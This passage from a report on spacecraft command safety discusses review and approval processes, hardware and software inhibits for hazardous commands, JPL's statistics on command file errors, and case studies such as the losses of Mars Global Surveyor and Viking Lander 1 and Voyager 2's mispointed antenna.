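The lead chooses and annotates the test data before reviewers see it. This saves them from searching thousands of telemetry values, and the lead knows best which ones matter. But the lead also wants the activity approved, and reviewers who follow the annotations may overlook whatever the lead overlooked. Denison and Maimone acknowledge that people have trouble noticing mistakes when colleagues have revised dozens of sequences many times, even though much of the review process exists to catch them. Comparing checksums before the meeting addresses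 part of this, because reviewers can arrive with a list of discrepancies to ask about.

### Less scrutiny for commands that can do less harm

*Command Errors* advises designers to separate dangerous commands from low-risk ones, so that a mission can check the low-risk files less exhaustively. Teams can also reduce the work by approving a file once, with conditions for its use, and then reusing it. A well-written file needs edits in only a few places when it has to change. Reviewers can concentrate on those edits only if the author can show that they don't affect the rest of the file.

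The TOPEX/Poseidon ocean satellite relied heavily on command files approved for reuse. Operators had to play back its tape recorders by real-time command three times a day, and approving each playback separately would have achieved little. Before launch, JPL staff built a library of predefined command files, and operators took most of their planned real-time commands from it. The team also prepared commands for emergencies, which helped when the satellite had problems early in the mission.

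Mars Observer's team went further and exempted a class of commands from the flight team's scrutiny. Scientists were originally going to control their own instruments, with the flight team acting as a "port" for their commands, but concerns before launch had led to the more cautious process with two conferences. A working group studied that process, aiming to handle 50% more commands with the same staff.

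The group concluded that managers did not need to scrutinize non-interactive commands, because the spacecraft's design prevented these commands from endangering it and ground software already checked much of what the managers were checking. About 85% of non-interactive commands needed no significant spacecraft or ground resources, and the group put these in a new class called Express.

To send an Express command, a scientist placed a file in the database by 10 a.m. and emailed a standard form to two flight teams. An engineer authorized a script, which checked that the file came from the team responsible for that instrument. The script also tested the syntax and the range of each value, and translated the file. If the script found an error, it stopped and sent a failure message to the engineer, who could reject the file or help the scientist correct it. If the file passed, mission control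 ran a second script to find a transmission window and queue the file.

Under this system, flight team members started the scripts and dealt with failures, but they did not judge whether the commands made sense. If a scientist requested the wrong exposure time but it was within the permitted range, the spacecraft would use it. The scientist who wrote the command had the most to lose from such a mistake, because they would lose an observation but the spacecraft would not be in danger.

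Processing time fell from an hour or more per file to 15 minutes at most, and Brooks and Torgerson estimate that capacity rose by a factor of 2.5. They also claim that the change reduced risk. They argue that examining each command adds less safety than examining and testing the process that produces low-risk commands, then automating it so that nobody can bypass it without permission.

The argument is reasonable for format errors, which software detects more reliably than tired managers do. Brooks and Torgerson report that managers found few errors, if any, when they checked these forms. But JPL lost the spacecraft in August 1993, before mapping began and with only some of the new procedures in place, so nobody could compare error rates under the full workload. The gain in speed is therefore better supported than the reduction in risk. The exemption also depends on the spacecraft's design.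 Managers could stop reading instrument commands because those commands could not harm the vehicle, which isn't true of commands to thrusters or flight software.

In an emergency, a mission may let operators notify a manager instead of getting approval. If IBEX points too far from the Sun while its instruments are at high voltage, the operations center notifies the mission operations manager and immediately sends a fixed set of commands to lower the voltage, which takes about 20 minutes to run. The team has agreed on this response in advance, so operators don't need the three approvals required for a new command file. Childers accepts similar arrangements if the team has trained for them and tested the procedure on a simulator.

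### Overseeing the process

A team that relies on its process for safety needs somebody to examine that process. JPL gave this job to command assurance engineers. *Mission operations and command assurance* describes how they started on a spacecraft team and later became an independent team that reported directly to project management.

The work began on the Voyager project in 1985, after command-related problems increased. Assurance engineers traced each real-time command from the first request to the final approval for transmission. They set strict test requirements and had every flight team send a representative to command meetings. They also analyzed problem reports and recommended changes to the procedures.

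On Voyager, an assurance engineer also led the real-time commanding, which made changes easy to put into practice but left the engineer partly assessing their own work. On Magellan, which mapped Venus, a separate team assessed the process from outside and made recommendations that other people had to adopt. TOPEX/Poseidon combined the two arrangements, with an independent team that could also write procedures. That team was in place well before launch and could apply lessons from the earlier missions while the procedures were still in draft. JPL reports that its projects benefited significantly, but it was assessing its own program.

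NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Rules for the Design, Development, Verification, and Operation of Flight Systems* (2025) describes it as best practice to keep command procedures, scripts and mission databases under formal version control. Knowledgeable colleagues should review changes, and the team should verify them in an up-to-date simulation where possible. These practices are meant to ensure that operators use only tested procedures that match the current flight software, and that they always know what they are commanding.

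Routine command loads may need less rigorous testing, and Goddard relies on its senior engineers' experience to decide when they do. The rule gives reviewers no veto. A project that departs from it is expected to present its reasons and an assessment of the added risk to Goddard's engineering leadership.

### What a signature adds

A second reader can find errors, but there is little evidence that approvers do. The managers on Mars Observer found almost no errors, but they were reviewing the commands least likely to contain serious ones. Denison and Maimone expect their checksum comparison to improve discussion in reviews, but they don't count the errors that reviewers caught without it. An expert can notice that a sequence is a bad idea, which a syntax checker can't, so a review probably finds more problems when the reviewers consider the sequence's purpose and starting conditions and leave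 the syntax to software.

The prospect of a review also makes people prepare. Curiosity's lead has to gather the test results, fix the versions and explain each warning before the internal meeting. Testers run the comparison program before they write the documents, when a missing test is still easy to run. Mistakes corrected at this stage would not appear in the minutes, so when a meeting approves everything, the minutes can't show whether people had already corrected the problems or nobody looked closely.

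A signature also establishes who is responsible. Childers holds the entire operations team responsible for mission assurance and the operations manager ultimately accountable for it. If everyone is responsible for a check, each person may assume that somebody else has done it. Initials on a dated form identify who did the check and whom to ask if something goes wrong, but they don't prove that the person read carefully. The completed IBEX form gives the start of one maneuver window as "18:59:3", with the last digit missing. The error is in the form's header and is harmless in a 20-hour window, but nobody corrected it.

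Adding signatures can make this worse. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 20% of errors. Two such reviewers working independently would both miss only 4%. But if four people sign, and each relies on the others and misses 70%, an error has a 24% chance of getting past all of them. The four would then catch fewer errors than the single careful reviewer, while spending four times as much time in meetings. The real figure could be higher than 24%, because reviewers who read the same annotated package tend to miss the same things.

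These percentages are only illustrations, and neither Brooks and Torgerson nor Denison and Maimone measured how attention changes as a mission adds approvers. The 120 daily items of paperwork on Mars Observer make the concern plausible, as does the false alarm about software versions that Curiosity's operators learned to dismiss. A project could learn more by recording which step caught each error, including errors the author corrected while preparing for the review. If the third person to sign a form catches nothing in a year, and nobody prepares differently because of that signature, the project could drop it or give that person a separate question to answer.

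## Hazardous commands and the locks built into the spacecraft

A hazardous command is one that could cause serious or irreversible harm if it is sent or run at the wrong time. One example is a command to fire the explosive bolts that hold a heat shield in place. Another is a command to switch off the radio receiver, because no later command from Earth could switch it back on. Reviewers can miss a dangerous command, and faulty software can issue one that no reviewer saw, so engineers also build inhibits into the spacecraft. An inhibit is a physical or software barrier that must be removed before a hazardous function can operate.

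### Harm from acting and harm from failing to act

A mission-critical command does harm if it fails to take effect. JPL defines mission-critical events as those that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, such as entering orbit or unfolding solar arrays. Hayden and Tumer found that engineers at Goddard and at Johnson Space Center, which runs human spaceflight, generally use "critical event" for an anomaly or a hazardous condition. Two NASA engineers could therefore use the same phrase for opposite problems. IAASS's 2018 safety standard for crewed commercial spacecraft, *Commercial Human-Rated System Certification*, uses the clearer terms "must-work" and "must-not-work" functions.

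The same command can be both hazardous and mission-critical. For example, a lander's engine must shut down at touchdown and not before. The two risks need opposite remedies, because engineers add alternative paths to make a function more likely to work and barriers to make it less likely to happen by accident.

Sometimes the best protection is not to build a hazardous command into the spacecraft. In rule 1.40, Goddard Space Flight Center advises designers to avoid giving operators any way to turn off the command receiver or power down the whole spacecraft. If the spacecraft can temporarily become unable to receive commands, it should be able to recover by itself.

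### Arming and firing a pyrotechnic device

Pyrotechnic devices are small explosive charges that cut bolts, open valves and release parachutes. In a common type, an electric current sets off the charge. The US Space Force's *Range Safety User Requirements Manual* (Space Systems Command, 2022, paragraph 13.2.1) distinguishes three circuits. The firing circuit carries current to the device, the control circuit operates the safety switches in the firing circuit, and the monitor circuit reports their status.

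Suppose a spacecraft has to release an instrument cover after launch. A typical arm-and-fire design has two switches in the firing circuit, called "enable" and "fire", and works in five steps:

1. **Power inhibited.** Both switches stay open during normal operations. If a software fault closes one of them, the other still blocks the current. Paragraph 13.5.1.1 requires electrical safety devices to stay in their safe state, or return to it, when they lose power.
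2. **Arm.** A command closes the enable switch. Until then, a lone fire command does nothing, whether it came from a corrupted bit, a wrong file or an operator who picked the wrong item from a menu.
3. **Confirm by telemetry.** The team or the onboard software reads the switch's position from the monitor circuit. This catches an arm command that had no effect, and also a switch that was already closed before anyone commanded it.
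4. **Fire within a time window.** The software accepts the fire command only for a set period after arming, perhaps 60 seconds. This protects against a fire command that arrives late and against an operator who arms the device and then forgets about it.
5. **Return to safe.** The software opens both switches and checks that they have opened. If the enable switch stayed closed and also served other devices, a single mistaken command could fire one of them.

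The confirmation is useful only if it shows the equipment's actual state. For the safety console at the launch pad, paragraph 5.2.2 requires monitor circuits to show the status of critical equipment, not just that somebody sent a command. Paragraph 13.3.6.4 requires the "safe" indication to end before the "armed" indication begins, so a moving switch can't appear to be in both positions at once.

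A main engine can use the same pattern with valves. One valve keeps propellant away from the engine until it is opened to arm the system, and a second valve starts the burn. An engine may run for many minutes, so shutting it down on time is also mission-critical. For the first use of thrusters, Goddard Space Flight Center recommends a time limit where possible (rule 1.19), because thrusters that push the wrong way can spin a spacecraft too fast for it to recover.

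Goddard also recommends live telemetry and commanding during critical operations, but accepts that planetary missions can't have them when signals take too long. Near Mars, onboard software therefore has to do the confirming, and nobody on Earth can intervene between the arm and fire commands.

### How many inhibits the standards require

Space Systems Command bases the number of inhibits on the worst result of a failure. These are its general criteria, for systems that have no specific ones:

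| Possible result | Inhibits required | Inhibits that can fail before the last one | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic hazard | 3 | 2 | 3.2.1 |
| Critical hazard | 2 | 1 | 3.2.2 |
| Marginal hazard | 1 | 0 | 3.2.3 |

Goddard defines a catastrophic hazard as one that could kill someone or destroy the spacecraft, launch vehicle or ground facility, and a critical hazard as one that could cause severe injury or major damage.

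Explosives have their own criteria. Circuits that ignite solid rocket motors with low-voltage initiators need at least three independent inhibits (13.4.1.1). Less dangerous electrically fired devices need two, at least one of them mechanical, such as a safing plug, unless the range approves an alternative (13.4.1.2). A technician installs a safing plug by hand to break the circuit, and an arming plug to complete it. A cover-release circuit with one switch and one safing plug therefore has two inhibits on the pad but only the switch in flight. The range manual's rules are mainly meant to protect people and property during launch preparations and launch, so the mission team has to decide whether one inhibit is enough after launch.

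Under paragraphs 3.2.6 to 3.2.8, an inhibit must be independent, verifiable, and made of electrical or mechanical hardware. Operator controls don't count, because they only control an inhibit. By this standard, a password, a confirmation box or a software check doesn't count either.

A non-mandatory guidance note in the manual describes two designs that seem to have two inhibits but don't. In one, two relays (electrically operated switches) in the control circuit must both close before a single relay in the firing circuit closes. Only that last relay is in the path of the firing current, so the design has one inhibit. In the other, both relays are in the firing circuit, but one command closes them together. Under the note, each inhibit needs a separate action, and two inhibits aren't independent if a single failure can defeat both.

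These requirements also apply to NASA's robotic missions. NASA and Space Force range safety staff jointly developed the technical requirements in NASA's payload safety standard, NASA-STD-8719.24, which covers uncrewed orbital and deep-space payloads. According to NASA's *Updates to Payload Safety Policies Support New and Existing Programs* (2022), the revised standard reflects the edition of the range manual then in force, including the volume with the inhibit counts. The December 2022 edition mainly updated the names of organizations.

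Requirement 4.3.1 of NASA's human-rating standard sets a lower minimum for crewed systems, which is tolerance of at least one failure that could lead to a catastrophe. Two independent inhibits would meet it for a function that must not operate. The project's design and safety analysis sets the actual level of tolerance.

Software has separate requirements. NASA's *Safety-Critical Software Design Requirements* reproduces and explains paragraph 3.7.3 of NPR 7150.2D, the agency's software engineering rules. The paragraph applies to mission-critical software as well as safety-critical software. NASA classes software as safety-critical if, for example, it contributes to a hazard, controls one or limits the damage. Several of the paragraph's 12 items bear directly on hazardous commands:

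- The software must reject commands that arrive out of sequence if running them in that order could cause a hazard (item e).
- It must check the prerequisites before it runs a safety-critical command (item h).
- No single software event or action may initiate an identified hazard (item i).
- An operator who overrides a software function must take at least two independent actions (item d).
- The software must start in a known safe state and be able to put the system into one (items a and l).

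For the instrument cover, item e would block a fire command that came before the arm command. Under item h, the software might also block the arm command while the thrusters were firing. Item i rules out a single "release cover" command that closes both switches. For overrides, NASA suggests using different kinds of input, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or separate windows, because an operator who has learned to click "yes" twice in the same place could do so without thinking.

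Goddard dropped its own rule on safety inhibits in 2022 because safety requirements already covered it. Its remaining advice on propulsion (rule 1.24) is more flexible than the range manual. It recommends an electrical disconnect plug "and/or" a set of restrictive commands to prevent the propulsion system from operating accidentally on the ground, which can injure people or damage parts.

### One sequence, two commands

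If the arm and fire commands each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being sent by mistake, and the two mistakes are unrelated, the chance of both in the same year is 1 in a million. The time window makes an accidental firing even less likely.

Suppose an engineer puts both commands in one sequence that arms the device, waits ten seconds, checks that the enable switch is closed and fires. An operator can now release the cover by starting this sequence on the wrong day, and the second command adds no protection against that mistake. If the chance of the mistake is 1 in 1,000, the risk is a thousand times higher than before.

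The other safeguards don't help either. The commands arrive in the right order, so the software accepts them. The fire command falls within the time window because the engineer wrote it that way. The check on the enable switch passes because the sequence has just closed that switch. These safeguards still protect against a stray bit or a lone fire command, but not against a complete and correct sequence that runs at the wrong time.

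A ground script that sends the two commands separately has the same weakness, even though telemetry would show a normal arming and firing. Having two operators send one command each is better, but both could still make the same mistake if they relied on the same wrong clock or timeline.

The guidance note's requirement for one action per inhibit and item i of NASA's software rules would both rule out this design if starting the sequence counts as a single action. But a checker that examines commands one at a time would not flag it, since each command removes only one inhibit. A team could add a flight rule against putting both commands in the same sequence. The checker would then also have to follow calls between sequences, because a master sequence could start one file that arms the device and another that fires it.

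For some events, the team must store both commands on board. A spacecraft arriving at Mars, for example, has to fire its engine or release its heat shield before anyone on Earth could respond to telemetry. The extra protection then has to come from a step that the sequence can't perform.

One option is to add a third inhibit that only a separate command from Earth can remove, and to send that command shortly before the event. If the team removes the inhibit 2 days before the end of a 200-day cruise, a sequence that starts by mistake on a random day has a 1% chance of starting after the removal. If the chance of a mistaken start is still 1 in 1,000, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000. This works only if the team does not send the command in the same package of files as the sequence.

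The other option is to require a physical condition that the sequence can't create, such as the deceleration of a spacecraft entering an atmosphere. The condition has to be a reliable sign of the event. Mars Polar Lander's computer shut down the engine about 40 meters above the surface because of a false touchdown signal from its landing gear. Hayden and Tumer argue that checking the altimeter, or whether the legs were still deploying, could have prevented the shutdown. Goddard Space Flight Center advises against using a micro-switch, a small mechanical contact, as the only trigger for an automatic action or as an onboard interlock (rule 1.46), because these switches have been unreliable on past missions.

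### Protection from every source of commands

Ground review protects the spacecraft only from commands that reviewers examine. An inhibit in the firing circuit blocks the current whether the fire command came from an uplinked file, an old sequence in memory, fault protection or an onboard planner. The Spirit rover had similar protection by luck when it reran the previous sol's arm sequences. An earlier error had blocked arm motion, so the arm stayed still even though nobody knew that the wrong files were running.

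Software inhibits are less complete than hardware ones. They stop only commands that pass through the checking software, and a fault in that software could affect both the check and the command. A hardware switch doesn't have this weakness unless the same software can also close it.

Control of the arm command matters as much as the inhibit itself. If an onboard planner can send only the fire command, a planning error can't release the cover. If it can send both, the inhibits still protect against a stray command, but not against a planner that sends both at the wrong time. A mission can give onboard software wide control over routine activities and still reserve the arm commands for people on Earth. The range manual includes a similar separation on the ground. The pad safety console shows whether the rocket's self-destruct system is armed, but paragraph 5.2.2 requires that it have no means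 of sending that system's commands.

Even a well-designed inhibit doesn't protect against a mistake in the plan. If the team arms the device for the right reason but has the wrong release date, the fire command will still work, so a person or program has to check the plan.

### When a lock stops something the mission needs

Every barrier is another part that can fail when the mission needs the function. Suppose each switch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck closed and the same chance of failing to close, and that the failures are independent.

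| Arrangement | Chance that stuck switches complete the circuit | Chance that the device can't fire |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three switches in a row | 1 in a billion | 3 in 1,000 |
| Two separate rows of three | 2 in a billion | 9 in a million |

Three switches in a row make an accident far less likely but triple the chance that the device fails when needed. A second row of three solves most of that problem, but the design then requires six switches instead of one, with more wiring, mass and testing. The second row helps much less if the failure of a shared power supply or connector can disable both rows.

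Inhibits also take time to remove. The command to close a leaking valve shouldn't need arming, confirmation and a time window, because the delay could be worse than closing the valve by mistake. Item j of NASA's software rules requires the software to respond to an abnormal condition in time to prevent a hazardous event. Designers therefore have good reason to lock hazardous commands but leave the commands that restore a safe state unlocked.

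NEAR's aborted burn at Eros shows how a safeguard can go wrong when stopping is the dangerous choice. The acceleration limit that ended the burn was in software rather than a hardware inhibit, but it still blocked an action the mission needed. Engineers had treated the abort as the safe response, so exceeding one badly chosen limit triggered it. The abort script was also faulty. Hayden and Tumer record that it selected the thrusters instead of the reaction wheels, which turn a spacecraft without using fuel. When a burn must happen on time, an abort command is itself hazardous and could reasonably require a second, independent sign of trouble before it runs.

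## Command errors that passed ground review

JPL counts the mistakes that get past its checks and calls them command file errors. This count is the closest thing to a public measure of how well those checks work.

### What JPL counts

Meshkat and Bryant (2013), in *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors*, give the definition that JPL's mission assurance staff use. Each of these is a command file error, whatever its consequence for the spacecraft:

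- a mistake in a command file that the team sent
- a mistake in the process of developing a file or delivering it to the spacecraft
- the omission of a file that the team should have sent

A command file can have correct contents and still be sent incorrectly or not at all. JPL's *Magellan Command Error Cause Lost of Four Mapping Orbits* describes a routine update to the radar pointing of the Magellan probe at Venus. The team did not follow a timing procedure and transmitted the files too close together. The probe went into safe mode, turned off its radar and lost four orbits of mapping. The Spirit rover reran old arm sequences because the new ones were never transmitted.

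*Command Errors* classes a message from the ground as an error if the spacecraft rejects it, enters a fault condition, suffers some harm or does not do what the team intended. By that definition, a skipped step that happened to do no damage would not count. JPL's definition is better for judging ground checks because it includes mistakes that happened to be harmless. But people have to notice a mistake before they can report it, and harmless ones are easy to miss.

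### Error rates per file

*The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors* (Meshkat, 2014) combines several kinds of JPL records. For each month of a mission, they include the number of files, commands and blocks (groups of commands) sent to the spacecraft, the number of errors, the number of products the flight team prepared, and a rating of how novel the work was. Databases of past errors provided details of their causes.

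Her simplest model treats every file sent as a trial with the same probability p of producing an error. If a team sends n files, the expected number of errors is n × p, and the actual number follows a binomial distribution. A spreadsheet calculates the expected number for each month and marks one, two and three standard deviations above it, so that a manager can see whether a bad month is unusual or within the normal range of chance.

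In a month of high novelty, such as the first months after launch or a month with an unusual activity like hitting a comet, the spreadsheet raises p by 50%. Meshkat assumes the 50% rather than deriving it from the data. For one sample project, she concluded that the errors after launch were not unexpected and that the team should expect an error about every two months during novel operations. A recent period without errors might be due to the team sending few, repetitive commands, as well as to its skill.

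Meshkat then checked which monthly measures rose and fell with the number of errors.

| Monthly measure | Correlation with command file errors |
|---|---|
| Files sent | 0.57 |
| Novelty of the work | 0.53 |
| Commands sent | 0.31 |
| Blocks sent | 0.30 |
| Products prepared by the flight team | 0.22 |

Together, the measures explained about half of the variation in errors, and files and novelty alone explained about 40%. Some of the remaining variation must be chance, because the model may predict half an error for a month, but the actual number of errors is always whole.

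Busy months also tended to involve more unfamiliar work (correlation 0.58), so the two effects are hard to separate. In a linear fit based on the published correlations, the number of files alone would explain about 33% of the variation, and novelty would add only about 6 percentage points. The evidence that unfamiliar work makes each file riskier is therefore weaker than the 0.53 correlation suggests. Meshkat describes a test of whether the binomial model fits the data but doesn't give the result.

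Her second model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each item's probability depends on the items feeding into it. It includes "soft" factors that affect the operators, such as training, communication between teams and the complexity of the work, and "hard" factors, such as software, written procedures and simulators. For one project, the network gave a 1.65% probability of a command error on average, 1.84% in the early phase or during critical events, and 0.78% in cruise, the period between launch and arrival. These figures depend on the probabilities that the model's builders put in, and are not error rates that JPL observed across its missions.

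Meshkat does not state whether the probability applies to one file or to some other unit of work. If it applies to one file, the binomial model gives these results for 100 files:

| Phase | Error probability per file | Expected errors in 100 files | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.65% | 1.65 | 19% |
| Early or critical | 1.84% | 1.84 | 16% |
| Cruise | 0.78% | 0.78 | 46% |

A team with the average error rate of 1.65% would have about a one in five chance of sending 100 files without a mistake, and a manager could easily take this for an improvement. If adding a reviewer halved the error rate, a project would have to send about 2,800 files with the reviewer and 2,800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Few projects could keep everything else constant for that long.

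The network is also of little help in judging review, because it has items for training, documentation, simulators and the usefulness of procedures but no separate item for people reading and approving a file. In Meshkat's analysis of the hard factors, making the procedures more useful had the largest potential for improvement, ahead of better simulators and software. A reviewer's checklist is presumably one of those procedures, but its share of the effect can't be determined from the model.

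NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* reports that three missions in flight were using Meshkat's findings, and that Europa Clipper was the first to apply them during design. Meshkat told NASA that before this work, teams knew their error rates but had no figures for the effect of different remedies.

### Older records of mistakes

Earlier studies counted mistakes in different ways, so their percentages aren't comparable with Meshkat's. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations* covers 1,580 anomaly reports that the Voyager and Magellan teams filed between 1977 and 1991. JPL analysts classified 38% of the errors as human. That category is wider than command errors, and the total includes only reported problems, so the 38% doesn't show how often people made mistakes in preparing commands.

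In *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, Prokop examined 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023 in which software behaved unexpectedly. Six of them, or 11%, began with a command or an operator's input. One was a Facebook outage, and another involved CAPSTONE, a small lunar spacecraft that temporarily lost communication in 2022 after a bad command. This delayed a course correction and nearly ended the mission. Prokop lists the loss of the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter as a code error, although she attributes it to an erroneous command in her summary. Counting it as a command error would raise the total to seven. She selected incidents for their serious results, so the list can't be used to estimate how often command errors occur.

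NASA's *Uplink Command Errors* (2005) recounts how repeated commanding problems on four missions (Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis) led JPL to review its whole uplink process. The review produced nine recommendations. The two that NASA considered most important were to give each command a unique and clear identifier and to train flight teams regularly in command processes. NASA reports that the rate of command errors fell on later JPL missions. The recommendations may well have helped, but later missions also differed in how much commanding they did and how novel their work was, which could explain part of the fall.

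### Phobos 1

Phobos 1, a Soviet probe, launched toward Mars in July 1988. On August 29, ground controllers sent it a software upload with a one-character error. According to The Space Review, the upload switched off the attitude control system, which keeps a spacecraft pointing in the right direction. Controllers would normally do that only in tests on the ground. The probe could no longer keep its solar panels facing the Sun, and its batteries drained.

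Roald Sagdeyev, who headed the institute responsible for the probe, blamed the omission of one character in an interview with a Moscow magazine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Prokop lists the command as "unchecked", so the case is better evidence of the danger of skipping a check than of the limits of checking. The public account also depends heavily on that interview, so it is less secure than the accounts of the NASA losses.

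Even a syntax check might not have caught the mistake. The probe accepted and acted on the faulty upload, so the text was apparently still valid to the flight software. A simulator that modeled attitude control would have been more likely to show the problem. The Space Review also blames the lack of safeguards in the probe's operating system. If engineers had removed the test function before launch or inhibited it, the missing character would probably have done much less harm.

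### Viking Lander 1

Viking Lander 1 had been on Mars for more than six years when its team lost contact with it in November 1982. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, reports that three of its four batteries were losing capacity. In August 1982, battery experts reviewed the problem and agreed on a new routine that would charge the batteries less often and discharge them more deeply. The team wrote the routine into a command sequence. A Deep Space Network station sent it on November 19, and the lander's next transmission never arrived.

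Engineers first suspected that a low-voltage switch had tripped. They soon realized that the new battery sequence had gone into the part of the lander's memory that held the pointing parameters for its main antenna. One of the lander's two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna. With the antenna pointing away from Earth, the lander could not send data home or reliably receive a correction.

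The project designed each sequence and sent it by teletype to the station, where staff entered it by hand. As the team's last check before transmission, analysts elsewhere recalled the entry from the station's computer and confirmed that its pattern of bits was right. This could catch a typing error at the station but not a wrong memory address in the project's request, because the station would have entered that address as requested. The battery experts had judged the charging strategy, not where the commands would be stored. Mudgway doesn't describe any check of the addresses.

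The team had a simulation program for the lander. After the loss, engineers used it to work out where the antenna would point if the computer treated the battery values as pointing angles. Mudgway doesn't record whether anyone had run it on the new sequence before uplink.

As a precaution, in January 1982 the team had given the lander a program to start transmitting if it heard nothing from Earth for about two months. The program was meant for a failed receiver, but it depended on the same antenna parameters as the normal radio link. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) says that engineers would listen for an automatic transmission on May 5, after four months of commands had brought no response. Because the lander never replied, the explanation is based on analysis of the commands, and engineers couldn't rule out an additional fault.

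### Mars Global Surveyor

Mars Global Surveyor was lost after ten years in space because of an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy. NASA's review board set out the sequence of events in NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007):

1. In September 2005, operators updated the direction in which the main antenna should point during an emergency. The orbiter had two redundant control systems, and the operators entered the number into them at different times and with slightly different precision.
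2. A later readout of the orbiter's memory revealed the difference, which was too small to matter. The team decided to correct it.
3. In June 2006, the team sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses. It disabled the limits on the movement of the solar panels and corrupted the emergency antenna direction.
4. On November 2, 2006, a command to turn the panels drove one of them against its physical stop. Fault protection wrongly concluded that the panel's drive was stuck and put the orbiter into an emergency orientation.
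5. In that orientation, sunlight overheated one of the two batteries. The power software mistook the heat for overcharging and stopped charging the battery.
6. The other battery couldn't supply the orbiter alone, and both were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna was pointing away from Earth, so controllers couldn't see what was happening.

The board that investigated the loss of Mars Global Surveyor found that the team had followed its procedures, but that the procedures were inadequate to catch the errors. In the Magellan timing error, by contrast, somebody had skipped a required step.

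A wrong address in a memory-write command is hard to catch from the command alone, because it can still be a valid address. To catch it, a reviewer or program needs a current map of what each address holds. Viking's team presumably needed such a map six years into its mission. A simulator would also miss the mistake unless it modeled the contents of memory.

The earlier readout had worked well as a check, though the difference it found was harmless. A similar comparison after the June 2006 correction could have exposed the two wrong values, and the team had five months to make it. Those values did no visible harm until the orbiter used them, much like the missing command in the NEAR probe's abort script.

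Reviewing the November command would not have been enough either. The command to move the solar panels was routine and would have been safe if the limits had still been in force, so reviewers who assumed they were would have had no reason to object. The November command was an error under the definition in *Command Errors* because it triggered a fault. JPL's definition, under which the June file was the error, is more useful for deciding where a check was missing.

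The mission had just started its fourth extension, with a smaller budget and staff. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but judged that such cuts can increase risk. It also concluded that the project should have reviewed the orbiter's control parameters periodically.

### Voyager 2

In July 2023, the Voyager team prepared a command to adjust the direction of Voyager 2's antenna. Reviewers found a wrong parameter, and the team rebuilt the command with the correct value. Project manager Suzanne Dodd told Cosmos that the team then accidentally sent the earlier version.

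Voyager 2's antenna turned two degrees away from Earth, and contact stopped on July 21. Because the spacecraft was more than 12 billion miles away, the antenna was pointing almost as far from Earth as the orbit of Jupiter, as Dodd explained in WVTF's *NASA loses contact with Voyager Two after a programming error on Earth* (2023).

Somebody noticed the mistake during review and the team corrected it, but the team then chose the wrong file to transmit. JPL's earlier recommendation to give each command a unique and clear identifier addresses the risk of sending the wrong file, although Dodd's account doesn't explain how the team had labeled the two versions. Comparing the outgoing file with the approved one, like the checksum comparison for Curiosity, would also address it if the comparison happened after the last person had handled the file.

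Engineers in Canberra detected a faint signal from Voyager 2, then transmitted a much stronger signal than usual with a command to turn its antenna back. According to NASA (2023), they had to wait 37 hours to learn whether the command had worked, and Voyager 2 resumed sending data on August 4. If the attempt had failed, the spacecraft would have realigned itself with Earth in mid-October, using the Sun and a bright star. Viking Lander 1 had no comparable way of finding Earth again after a command overwrote its antenna parameters.

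### The errors that review stopped

Dodd's account is unusual because it documents an error that reviewers caught. Such errors are normally missing from the statistics, since Meshkat's model includes only files that the team sent. The number of errors that review has stopped, at JPL or elsewhere, is therefore unknown.

Without that number, the rate of errors in transmitted files can't show how good the reviewers are. Each row of this table would produce the same 1.65% rate:

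| Files with an error before review | Share of those files that reviewers correct | Files with an error when sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.65% | None | 1.65% |
| 3.3% | Half | 1.65% |
| 16.5% | 90% | 1.65% |

Removing review would multiply the number of faulty files by ten in the last row and leave it unchanged in the first. The static checkers and simulators complicate the calculation further because they remove some errors before review, and the published figures omit those errors too.

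A project could estimate the share directly by planting known errors in practice files and counting how many its reviewers found. If they found 24 of 30, their true success rate on errors of that kind would probably be between 60% and 90%. The result would depend heavily on which errors were planted. Reviewers would probably find an amplifier warm-up that was a minute too short more easily than a well-formed memory write to the wrong address, the kind of error that ended two of these missions.

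## Commands written by software and reviewed on Earth

People made the mistakes behind these losses, but on many missions software writes part of what the ground team reviews. The author of a command is the person or program that chose it and its arguments, regardless of who reviews it. Using a program to write sequences on Earth gives the spacecraft no extra authority, as long as people still check and approve the sequences before uplink. However, reviewers may understand a program's work less well than a colleague's, or read it less carefully.

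### Sequences built from standard activities

JPL's ground teams have long used a process called Autogen, short for automated sequence generation. According to Mobility Engineering's *Automated Sequence Generation Process and Software* (2007), it cut the time to generate sequences from weeks to minutes and required fewer workers. NASA Tech Briefs lists Mars Global Surveyor, Mars Odyssey, the Spirit and Opportunity rovers and the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter among the missions that used it.

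Autogen is a script built around APGEN (Activity Plan Generator), a JPL program in which an engineer places activities on a timeline. APGEN expands each activity into smaller steps and schedules them. For the Ka-band spacecraft, an engineer might enter "send the day's data at 14:00". The software would schedule steps to turn on the amplifier at 13:55, turn on the modulator at 14:00, start the transmission and switch everything off afterwards. Autogen then runs the result through SEQ_GEN and other standard JPL tools, and produces the command files for uplink and matching files for the Deep Space Network, according to Mobility Engineering's *Automatic Command Sequence Generation* (2007).

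The engineer no longer has to remember the 300-second warm-up because it is part of the activity's definition. Every sequence built from that definition has the same delay, so if the delay is too short for a very cold tube, the error appears in every sequence until somebody corrects the definition. Reviewers can therefore gain a lot by examining the definition closely once, as with any file approved for reuse.

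NASA Tech Briefs credits Autogen with a significant reduction in mission risk, but the claim comes from a notice that also offers the software for licensing. Mars Global Surveyor used Autogen, but this did not prevent the memory write to the wrong addresses. That write was a one-off correction, which a library of standard activities presumably would not include.

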